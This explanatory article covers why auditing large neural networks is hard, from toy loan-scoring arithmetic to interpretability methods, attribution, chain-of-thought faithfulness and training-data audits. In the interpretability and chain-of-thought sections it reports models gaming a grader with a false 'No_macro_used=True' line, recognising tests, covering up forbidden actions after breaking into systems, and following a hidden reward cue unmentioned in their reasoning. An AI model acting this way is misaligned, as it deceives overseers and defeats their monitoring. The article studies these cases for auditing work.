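# Why trustworthiness, bias, training data and labels are hard to assess in large neural networks

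## What does an auditor of a large neural network have to find out?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output by doing arithmetic with many numbers, which are set by a training procedure rather than chosen by a programmer. People use neural networks to read medical scans, score credit applicants and write chatbot answers. An audit of a network is a structured attempt, by its maker or by outsiders, to establish whether it has certain stated properties. The auditor usually wants to know whether people can rely on the network for a given job, whether it treats groups of people differently, whether its training data suited the job, and whether the answers used to train and score it were correct. Each of these is harder to establish for a network with billions of numbers than for an ordinary program, partly because of how the network is built.

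### Layers and parameters

A toy network scores loan applicants from two inputs, yearly income and total debt, both in tens of thousands of dollars. The inputs go to two units that form a hidden layer, which is a stage of computation between input and output. Each unit multiplies income by one number and debt by another, adds the two products and a constant, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. Without this last, nonlinear step, extra layers would add nothing, because successive rounds of multiplication and addition can be combined into one. An output unit then multiplies the two results by two further numbers and adds the products and another constant to give the score.

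The multipliers and constants are the network's parameters, also called weights. Each hidden unit has three and so does the output unit, for a total of nine. Engineers call the constants "biases", a term unrelated to unfair treatment. Suppose the first hidden unit has multipliers 1 and −1 and constant 0, the second has −1, 2 and −1, and the output unit has 2, −3 and 0.5. For an applicant with income 4 and debt 3, the first unit gives 4 − 3 = 1, the second gives −4 + 6 − 1 = 1, and the score is 2 − 3 + 0.5 = −0.5. The hidden units' two results of 1 are activations, the values that units take for a particular input. Activations change from applicant to applicant, even though the parameters are fixed once training ends.

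Large networks do much the same arithmetic on a larger scale. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI put the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model online in November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. The size table in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters in 93 layers for that earlier model.

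Most of the total can be calculated by hand. All but one of the layers contain 896 small sub-networks called "experts", and a selection step chooses 16 of them to process each token (a word or piece of a word). An expert takes in 3,584 numbers and has 3,072 hidden units. If it holds three grids of multipliers of that size, as is usual in this design, it has 3 × 3,584 × 3,072 parameters, or about 33 million. With 896 experts in each of 92 layers, that comes to 2.72 trillion. Most of the small remainder is in the parts that carry information from one token to another. Only 104 billion parameters, under 4% of the total, are used to process any one token, and the selection changes from token to token.

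The parameters are also in no meaningful order. Shuffling the units of a hidden layer, along with the multipliers attached to them, does not change the network's outputs. A layer of ten units can be arranged in more than 3.6 million ways, so two networks may compute the same thing even if their files look entirely different.

### How training sets the numbers

The nine parameters of the toy network were arbitrary, and training does start from more or less random values. It also needs labels, the answers attached to examples. Say the label is 1 for an applicant who repaid and 0 for one who did not. The applicant above repaid, the network's score was −0.5, and the squared error is therefore (1 + 0.5)² = 2.25. The training procedure works out, for every parameter, how steeply the error would rise if that parameter went up slightly, and moves it a little in the opposite direction:

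new value = old value − step size × slope

With a step size of 0.001, none of the nine parameters changes by more than 0.036, but the score for this applicant rises from −0.5 to 0.52 and the error falls from 2.25 to 0.23. Training then repeats this procedure on the next examples. For a language model, the label is at first the next token in existing text. Later stages of training adjust the parameters to raise a grade given to whole answers or finished tasks. In both cases, the loop runs an enormous number of times.

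Nobody ever writes down a rule about debt. The adjustment that improved one applicant's score also changed the scores of nearly all the others, by amounts that nobody chose or would normally look at.

An auditor of conventional software has an easier job. A lender's written policy might require refusal when debts exceed 40% of income, and the source code will contain a line that makes this comparison, so the auditor can check the code against the policy. Real programs are long and full of mistakes, but each mistake is a departure from a written specification. Reading a network's source code helps little, because the same code can produce a good network or a bad one depending on the training data. There is usually no full specification to check the network against either. For example, nobody can define a dangerous skin lesion as a rule about pixels, so people train a network on labelled examples,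 which take the place of a specification.

An auditor therefore has to check the data as well as the program. Adel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, and apply two terms from software testing to data. In software, verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it solves the user's actual problem. For data, verification becomes "is the data right?" and validation becomes "is it the right data?", and a table of loan records can pass one check and fail the other.

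### What was intended and what was learned

Developers normally divide their labelled examples into a training set, which the network learns from, and a test set, which they hold back to score it on afterwards. They often keep a third set for choosing settings such as the step size. A network with enough parameters can memorise its training labels without learning anything that applies to new cases, and scoring it on the test set will expose this.

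Testing will not necessarily expose a network that has learned the wrong thing. *Assessing and Improving AI Trustworthiness* (2021), the proceedings of a US National Academies workshop, records an example from Katherine Heller of Duke University and Google. Developers typically built models for spotting serious skin lesions from pictures of patients who had already had surgery for them, and the models came to depend heavily on the surgical scars. Heller offered this as an illustration and gave no error rates. Scars predicted the label, so using them reduced the error during training. A model that relied on scars would also score well on a test set drawn from the same collection, because those pictures would contain the same scars. But the patients who most need the diagnosis have not had the surgery. Aleksander Madry of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said at the same workshop that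 success at a task does not mean that a model has learned the concepts its designers wanted.

The gap between what a network is meant to learn and what it learns also defeats the most obvious precaution against discrimination, deleting the sensitive column from the data. Adel and colleagues point out that in systems that predict reoffending, a deep network can infer race with high precision from neighbourhood and address.

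### Four properties, and what each one rests on

Trustworthiness here means the degree to which evidence supports relying on a system for a stated use. A scoring network might be trustworthy enough to rank loan applications that an officer will read anyway, but not to refuse applicants automatically. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) gives a usable form for such claims, though it deals only with robustness, the ability to keep working when conditions change. A claim has to name the system, the behaviour required of it, the threshold for passing and the conditions. Evidence can support or undermine the claim "This classifier keeps a minimum accuracy under image noise of a given severity", but passing that test does not show how well the classifier works in fog. Trustworthiness is a looser idea than robustness. The US standards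 institute NIST breaks it down into safety, security, privacy, fairness and several other requirements, and whether these can be combined into one measure is a separate problem.

Bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats groups of people, or in how often it makes mistakes about them. If a network decides loan applications, an auditor can compare its approval rates for men and women using its decisions and the applicants' sex. Comparing error rates also requires labels that show who would have repaid.

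Training data are valid if they are accurate, representative and relevant for the intended use. Adel and colleagues give the example of brain scans. People seldom have a scan without a reason, so a collection of scans can easily have a much higher rate of illness than the population. If the scans all come from one part of the world, a network trained on them may need adjusting before anyone uses it elsewhere. These problems can arise even if every scan is flawless, because validity depends on what the data are used for.

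Labels are adequate if they measure what the system's user cares about, and even labels without errors can fail this test. A clerk who records a repaid loan as a default has made a label error, because the entry is wrong by the dataset's own definition. If the dataset counts every payment a day late as a default, the entries may all be correct by that definition and still be a poor guide to who the bank should lend to.

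These properties are connected, as a small calculation shows. Suppose each test case has two possible answers, and a network gives the same answer as the label in 950 of 1,000 cases. Its maker reports 95% accuracy, but 30 of the labels are wrong. The network was right 920 times if all 30 wrong labels are among the cases where it agreed with the label, and 980 times if they are all among the cases where it disagreed. The true accuracy is therefore between 92% and 98%, and the test score alone cannot narrow that range. Correcting every label would settle the accuracy on these 1,000 cases, but only for the task as the dataset defines it. The result would apply to new cases only so far as they resemble the ones tested.

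A claim that a network is suitable for some use depends on its test score and on how closely the tested cases resemble real ones. The score depends on the labels, and the labels depend on how the task was defined. A fault in the labels or the task definition often doesn't show up in the score. Suppose the labels come from the past decisions of loan officers who were too harsh on one group. The network reproduces that harshness, and accuracy looks good because the test labels contain it too. A comparison of error rates between groups may also look good, because errors are measured against the same biased labels. A comparison of approval rates would show a gap, but not whether the gap was justified.

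### What the auditor is allowed to see

What an auditor can find out depends largely on their access to the system. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, they can also see the parameters and activations. Owotogbe and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access, which covers the code, documentation, data and the developer's own test results.

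Definitions of the access levels vary. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes training data in white-box access, and adds a grey-box level for a company that runs somebody else's model and has the logs and prompts but not the weights. A narrower definition of white-box access, covering only parameters and activations, is more useful here because an auditor can have the parameters without the training data. Anyone with enough storage can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and inspect every parameter, but the parameters don't include a list of the training examples.

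Developers largely decide who gets which kind of access. Internal teams may see everything, while outside researchers often have only black-box access, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026). Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that most outside assessments of the leading AI companies rely on public information and public products. When companies do give more access, they usually do so through individually negotiated contracts, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Some proposals would tie access to risk instead. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) matches three levels of access to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and suggests that black-box access might suit minor updates and low-risk models.

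### Two ways of being opaque

Even an auditor with access to everything may find the network opaque. Anders Søgaard, a professor at the University of Copenhagen, distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network has inference-opacity when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it produces a given output from a given input. It has training-opacity when they cannot say how its parameters came out of its training data. A refused applicant might ask what in the application led to the refusal, which is a question about inference, or what in the data on past customers led to it, which is a question about training.

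Søgaard wanted to know which features of networks are to blame. He considered five:

- size
- the use of continuous quantities
- nonlinear steps
- hidden units with no defined meaning
- incremental training, which adjusts the parameters on one small batch of examples after another

He tested each feature by adding it to a model that everyone finds transparent, such as a small decision tree (a short series of if-then questions), and seeing whether the model became opaque. Small decision trees are already nonlinear, and people can follow them. Scientists routinely work with continuous quantities, and with compound ones such as momentum. But no one can follow a tree with a million nested conditions, however simple each condition is. He concludes that size is enough to produce inference-opacity.

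Training-opacity comes from incremental training rather than from size, since in a very large tree one can still work out how any single entry came from the data. With incremental training, the final parameters can depend on the order in which the examples arrived, and developers often keep no record of that order. Even a network with two parameters may therefore be impossible to trace back to its data, unless the training procedure is guaranteed to reach the same result in any order.

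Søgaard found no small model with inference-opacity, but he does not claim to have proved that size is its only source. For an auditor, size may also be too crude an explanation. A plain weighted sum with a million inputs is too big to take in as a whole, but anyone can look up the multiplier on "postcode" and see whether it raises or lowers the score. In a deep network, the effect of one parameter depends on a great many others, and researchers dispute what, if anything, a single unit represents. An audit seldom requires understanding the whole model at once, but it does require being able to look up the part that matters, which the layers of a deep network prevent.

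Every step of a network's computation is explicit and could in principle be printed out, which isn't true of a doctor's diagnosis or a loan officer's hunch. In Søgaard's account, training-opacity also depends partly on record-keeping, because the path from data to parameters can be traced only if the training history is available. An auditor who wants to find out why a network turned out as it did therefore needs the developer's training logs as well as the weights, so the developer must have kept those logs.

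## Can the answers be read from the network's inner workings?

White-box access is enough for an auditor to understand the toy network that scores loan applicants. Its first hidden unit computes income minus debt, and the auditor can follow how the output unit uses the result. But Kimi K3 has about 253 million hidden units in its experts alone. Nobody gave those units a meaning, so an auditor who printed their activations would see a huge table of numbers without column headings.

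Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts of a network represent. They compare this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They first hoped that each hidden unit, or neuron, would stand for one recognisable thing, but many did not. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata recalls two discouraging studies from 2023. In one, the median neuron in a small one-layer language model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The other, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

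### Five features in two dimensions

The leading explanation for such mixtures was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French".

Suppose a layer has two units and the network needs to track five features. The units' two activations can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper, and each feature can have its own direction on the sheet. At most two directions can be at right angles to each other, so the five have to overlap. If they are spread evenly around a circle, neighbours are 72 degrees apart.

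To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the two activations by the two coordinates of that feature's direction and adds the products. If one feature is present at strength 1, the reading for any other feature is the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for features two steps apart. The next layer can then subtract 0.31 and replace negative results with zero.

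| Feature | Reading when only A is present | After the constant and the nonlinear step | Reading when A and C are present | After the constant and the nonlinear step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| B | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| C | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| D | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| E | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

When only A is present, the network detects A and nothing else. When A and C are both present, it misses both and wrongly detects B. The scheme is therefore useful only if features rarely occur together. If each feature appears independently in 1% of inputs, two or more appear together in about one input in a thousand, and that error rate may be acceptable in a network with too few units to give each feature its own.

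An auditor who examines a single unit in such a layer finds a mixture of A through E. If A's direction lies along the first unit, that unit's activation is 1 for A, 0.31 for B or E, and −0.81 for C or D. Each of the five is represented by a direction, and the parameter file does not list these directions.

Mixed neurons don't prove superposition, though. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways they can arise. In one, two features have directions at right angles to each other, but those directions are rotated 45 degrees from the axes of the two neurons. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though the features don't overlap.

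### Sparse autoencoders and what they leave out

If superposition is right, researchers need to find the directions before they can read anything. Their main tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activations of the first. It takes in the list of activations at one layer, h, and turns it into a much longer list of feature strengths, f, most of which should be zero. It then multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, ĥ. Training minimises

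loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the sum of the squared differences between the real and reconstructed activations. The second is a penalty for using features, and λ sets its strength. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use many features for every input, and these would be no easier to interpret than the neurons.

The penalty also makes the reconstruction less accurate. Suppose only feature A is present, at strength 1, and λ is 0.2. An exact reconstruction gives a loss of 0 + 0.2 = 0.20. Setting A's strength to 0.9 gives 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19, so training pushes the strength below its true value. Newer designs cap the number of active features instead, but they still have to leave something out.

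Researchers measure what the autoencoder misses by replacing h with ĥ and running the rest of the original network. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that this usually cut a language model's performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate is informal, based on extrapolated scaling curves, and covers an autoencoder at a single layer, whereas studying how features interact requires several. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that it seemed true to him, although the right curve is hard to find. What the autoencoder drops matters more to an auditor than how much it drops, because the missing part could easily contain a rare fault.

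Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The company's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that the autoencoders' approximation error "shows no signs of going away" and that results on practical tasks were mostly poor. The team had expected a classifier built on a few autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary one, but this was largely false. Attempts to remove knowledge from a model also went badly. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on the field, cites a similar result from AxBench, a test of detecting and steering concepts, in which sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines.

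Sparse autoencoders did help researchers find things nobody was looking for, such as a model's internal distinction between people and places it has facts about and those it doesn't. But Google DeepMind concluded that anyone who already knows what to look for is better off building a dataset of examples. This applies to much of an auditor's work, which starts with a specific question, such as whether the network uses a person's sex.

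### The argument that neurons were legible all along

Cammarata had helped build the case for superposition, but in October 2026 he argued that the case rested on misread evidence. In 2019 he and Chris Olah had found a group of connections in an image model, InceptionV1, that seemed to spread a car feature over several unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to retrieve. When Cammarata looked again, he found that no later neuron reads that combination. This was the only such example the two had published, and he knows of no other.

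Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% of those in the retrained network were. Superposition predicts that a smaller network will pack unrelated things together. As he reduced the network's size over a 300-fold range, Cammarata instead saw neurons become coarser. A smaller network had one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had many for particular kinds of car.

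Cammarata's evidence for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in this model can have positive or negative activations, and he counts the two signs, or "poles", separately. About 90% of poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Many apparent mixtures of jobs arose as a neuron's original job expanded during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how he treats weak activations and what he counts as one job.

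A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests the claim on another Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations among the model's expert neurons raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron. Using only a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also simulate the neuron well enough to undo 73% of the repairable damage from removing it. The simulation is the more impressive result, because random text is an easy comparison. The researchers accept that some neurons really are mixtures.

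Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. They describe a neuron in a Llama model that fires when a text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The inputs look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron contributes the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

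The most substantial reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), kept the 2.9% limit on the rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The group also found that much of the expert neurons' apparent tidiness in two other models came from the selection step, which sorts similar tokens together before the neurons receive them. The group has not yet run that check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

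These results do not contradict Cammarata's claim about individual neurons, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately, but they do limit what an auditor could do with it. Reading 286,000 descriptions for a single token would take more than three days at one a second. Software can read faster, but somebody still has to work out how the neurons combine. Another pseudonymous writer, testingthewaters (2026), notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the techniques work on models with unpublished architectures.

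If most neurons do have a describable function, auditors can look up the relevant part of a network, which had seemed impossible in deep networks. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons chosen by their descriptions generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models through further training.

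### Turning activations into sentences

Instead of naming the parts, a method that Anthropic published in May 2026 produces a few paragraphs of English about the whole list of activations at one token. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two copies of the language model under study:

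1. They run the model on some text and record its activations, h, at one layer and one token.
2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed request to describe an activation, with h inserted where one of the request's tokens would be. It writes a description.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, receives the description and nothing else. It turns the words back into a list of numbers, ĥ.
4. The squared difference between h and ĥ is the training signal. The reconstructor's parameters move so as to shrink it, and the verbalizer earns a higher reward the smaller it is.

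The verbalizer can do well only if its description contains the information the reconstructor uses to recover the numbers. It could in principle write in a private code, and some early runs did end in garbled text while the reconstructions improved. The researchers prevented this mainly by first training both copies on ordinary summaries. They produced these by asking Claude Opus 4.5 to read a text and imagine what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at its end, which they acknowledge introduces unknown biases. In the finished systems, paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

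The reconstruction score is the fraction of variance explained. If always guessing the average activation gives an error of 1 and the autoencoder gives an error of 0.3, the score is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The initial training on summaries brought the score to 0.3–0.4, and the full procedure brought it to 0.6–0.8. So these systems, like sparse autoencoders, lose part of the signal.

Anthropic used descriptions of the model's internal activity to investigate a fault before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The descriptions contained references to Russian long before any Russian appeared in the answer, and in one case before the only obvious cue in the prompt, the word "vodka". The researchers suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original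 language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

In another test, researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator and then relied on its own figure. A separate method for tracing influence through the network supported this. In a training run of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, the instructions forbade macros. The model used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model's output never mentioned. The descriptions also showed signs that models recognised tests as tests, and they helped automated auditors find a planted fault.

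Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the descriptions to check whether they correspond to something the model uses. In one test, Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description contained the word "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", changed related words too, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into numbers. When they added the difference to the model's activations, the model ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead, but only in about half of the attempts.

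### Why a readable description can be false

The training signal does not reward truth, so a false statement can earn a reward if it moves the reconstruction in the right direction. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage never mentioned. The name is wrong, but it moves the reconstruction towards Korean dynastic history, which is the right subject. When the researchers deleted single claims from descriptions, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim on the right subject did more harm than deleting an irrelevant one.

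False claims were common, and further training did not reduce them. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than those about names and quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often true. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes and confirm anything important by other means.

They could establish all this by comparing the descriptions with the input text. No such text exists for claims about what the model is planning or suspecting, so the error rate for those claims is unknown. The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it may add inferences that the activation does not contain. It may also miss things. A model with a hidden trigger might be unable to put the trigger into words, and in the search for the planted fault, a system trained on a later layer missed terms that one trained on an earlier layer had found.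 Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token becomes impractical beyond roughly ten thousand tokens.

### Why two laboratories gave up on complete explanation as their main aim

Google DeepMind moved away from reverse-engineering whole networks during 2025, and its team wrote that it had been "disappointed" by progress, including its own. The problems it lists include the errors of sparse autoencoders and self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers disable one part, so the experiment understates what the disabled part was doing. Models had also begun to work through long tasks with many steps, which most of the techniques handle badly. The team now judges a method by whether it does something measurable, such as uncovering a hidden goal, and tries simple methods first. It still regards explaining a network completely as one of several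 approaches that might work.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Claude models had broken into real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the company needed to find out why. The team also expects a model's output to reveal less and less of what the model is doing. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that put activations into words, but Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

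Cammarata is more hopeful than either team about complete explanation, but his evidence doesn't show that the teams made the wrong choice. Even if nine in ten neurons had a clear function, a full account of one answer could still be too long for anyone to use.

### Explaining a single decision

An applicant who is refused a loan needs an explanation of that decision, not of the whole network. Attribution methods try to provide one by scoring how much each input contributed to a particular output.

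The toy network shows how they work. For the applicant with income 4 and debt 3, both hidden units are active, and the arithmetic of all nine parameters collapses into

score = 5 × income − 8 × debt + 3.5 = 20 − 24 + 3.5 = −0.5

A common method multiplies each input by the slope of the score with respect to that input. This gives income +20 and debt −24, so debt mattered more. An equally reasonable method sets each input to zero and measures how the score changes. Without the debt, the score would be 8.5, so debt contributed −9. Without the income, it would be −14.5, so income contributed +14 and mattered more. Both calculations are correct, but they disagree because the first measures how steeply the score changes around this applicant's actual income and debt, while the second compares the applicant with an imaginary person who has no debt or no income. A company that reports "the main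 reason for refusal" has chosen one such method and may not have disclosed which.

The formula also changes from one applicant to another. With a debt of 2 instead of 3, the second hidden unit drops to zero, and the score becomes 2 × income − 2 × debt + 0.5. A network with millions of units can have an enormous number of such formulas.

Nobody can do this arithmetic by hand for pictures or long texts, so people tend to judge an attribution by whether it looks sensible. A better check is to replace the trained parameters with random ones. This removes everything the network learned, so an explanation that still looks convincing cannot have come from the training. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) gather evidence that attribution methods, sparse autoencoders and some causal analyses can fail this check. The title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning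 study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against explicit alternatives. An attribution map, for example, can be tested against maps from untrained networks.

An outside auditor who cannot see the parameters has a harder task, because the company supplies the explanations as well as the decisions. An explanation of one decision also applies to similar cases, so the auditor can test it against the decisions on similar applicants, if there are any. For example, an application might have thirty entries, and an explanation might cover only applicants in the same half of the range as the original applicant on every entry. If the entries were independent and each split applicants evenly, only about one applicant in a billion (2³⁰) would be covered. Real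 entries are correlated, which makes matches more common, but explanations often cover much narrower ranges. The auditor could submit invented applications close to the original, provided that the company allows it and states which applications the explanation is meant to cover. Even then, a successful check confirms only one applicant's explanation.

### Does a model's written reasoning show what drove its answer?

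Many language models also write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that comes before the answer. This text may not show how the model reached its answer. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it reflects what drove the answer. They can test this by changing something in the prompt, seeing whether the answer changes, and checking whether the chain of thought mentions what they changed.

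Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on Opus 4.6. The model always gave an odd number when asked for a random one. They then added a line of code to its instructions that specified a small reward for even numbers, and it almost always gave an even number, without ever mentioning the reward. The line must have been the cause, since nothing else had changed. They also edited the description of the model's activations to refer to a penalty instead of a reward and fed the difference back into the model, which made odd answers more common. The effect was fragile, as it depended on the size of the reward and did not seem to occur through the public version of the model. But the test shows that a cause can be detectable inside the network even when it is missing from what the model writes.

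A model can also write out correct working and then give a wrong answer. On some mathematics problems, Opus 4.6 repeatedly worked out the correct answer but then gave a different one, such as 48 instead of 24. An auditor who read only the working would have missed the error. Anthropic's researchers suspected that the model had memorised incorrect labels for these problems.

Auditors have less written reasoning to check in recent models. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that someone reading it is less able to catch a problem. If a model can do more of a task without writing anything down, the absence of suspicious sentences is weaker evidence that nothing suspicious happened, though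 neither finding shows that what these models write is false.

### What would a faithful explanation prove?

If an auditor did obtain a faithful explanation, as exact as the formula for the toy network, it could prove that a fault exists. A term for the applicant's sex in the formula would show that the network used sex in that decision, even if its maker had promised otherwise. An explanation showing that the skin-lesion models relied on surgical scars would have exposed a fault that their test scores might not reveal.

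Finding no fault in a network is much weaker evidence than finding one. Nanda, quoted by Henry (2026) in *Whatever the Odds*, expects interpretability to be able to show that a model is misaligned (pursues aims its makers did not intend), "but failure to do so tells us little". The same applies to bias. A network that isn't given people's race can infer it from their addresses, and an explanation that lists only the address will look harmless to anyone who doesn't know how closely the two are linked.

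Even a complete and exact formula would not show whether a network is biased. The toy network subtracts 8 points for each unit of debt. If lenders have charged one group higher interest in the past, that group will have more debt and lower scores. The formula does not include those past charges or show whether people refused loans would have repaid them. To check for bias, an auditor would still have to compare the network's decisions about many people.

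Reliability also has to be judged across many cases. A network can make one decision for a sound reason and still have a high error rate on other inputs, particularly where other hidden units become active and a different formula applies. An explanation can also accurately describe a rule that the network learned from bad examples. In the case of the Russian answers, the descriptions of activations gave Anthropic's researchers a suspicion, which they confirmed by searching the training data. An outside auditor with the weights but no training data could not have confirmed it that way.

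## Can the training data be checked?

Anthropic's researchers could explain the Russian answers because they were able to search the training data. An outside auditor with the same access to a model's full training data would still have far too much to read.

C4, a cleaned collection of English web pages that Google researchers built for training language models, holds about 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens. At roughly three-quarters of an English word per token, this is about 117 billion words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 3,900 years to finish it. C4 is small by recent standards. FineWeb, which the company Hugging Face released in 2024, has about 15 trillion tokens and would take about 375,000 years to read at the same rate.

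Auditors can read a random sample instead, which works well for common content. If 200 of 1,000 randomly chosen pages are advertising, the share in the whole corpus is probably between 17.5% and 22.5%, however large the corpus is. Samples are much worse at ruling things out. An auditor who reads 10,000 documents without finding a certain kind of content can be 95% confident that it makes up less than about 3 in 10,000 of the total (3 divided by the sample size, as a general rule). C4 could still contain about 110,000 such documents. If it contained only 250, the auditor would have to draw about 4.3 million documents to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Reading those would take 46 years, and the auditor would also have to recognise the document.

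### Two audits of public collections

Software can scan a whole corpus, but somebody has to decide what it should look for. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined the C4 corpus in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. Google's patent search contributed more text than any other website, and some of the patents were machine translations. The corpus also contained examples from the test sets that researchers use to score language models.

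Google's researchers had dropped every page that contained a word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. The finished corpus doesn't show what this filter removed, so Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without the filter. Their most important result was an estimate that it had removed 42% of the documents in African American English, against about 6% of those in English associated with white Americans. The exact figures are rough because they depend on software that guesses a text's dialect, but the gap is large.

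LAION-5B, a public list of 5.85 billion links to captioned images, shows how rare a serious problem can be. In 2023, when the list had been public for more than a year, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 suspected images of child sexual abuse in it, about one in every 1.8 million entries. A random sample of a million images would more likely than not have contained none. Thiel used a classifier's scores to choose which images to check against databases of digital fingerprints of known abuse images. This method misses images that investigators don't already know about, so the true number was probably higher. The maintainers withdrew the list and published a cleaned version in 2024.

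### What developers disclose

Outsiders could carry out both audits because the collections were public, but the leading developers do not publish their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about their main models. Topics include the size of the training data, its languages and whether any third party has direct access to it. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024, though the two averages are not strictly comparable because the researchers had rewritten the questions and added companies. Still, most of the companies scored in both years lost points, and some no longer disclosed information they had disclosed before.

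Training data was among the topics companies revealed least about. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests on which it reported scores. IBM scored 95 for disclosure, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Wan and colleagues infer from this gap that disclosure depends mostly on how much a company cares about it. A company can still get a high score for fully describing poor data.

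The training data of downloadable models is not much easier to check. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. There are exceptions outside this group. For example, a Swiss public consortium released a model's weights, data and training code together.

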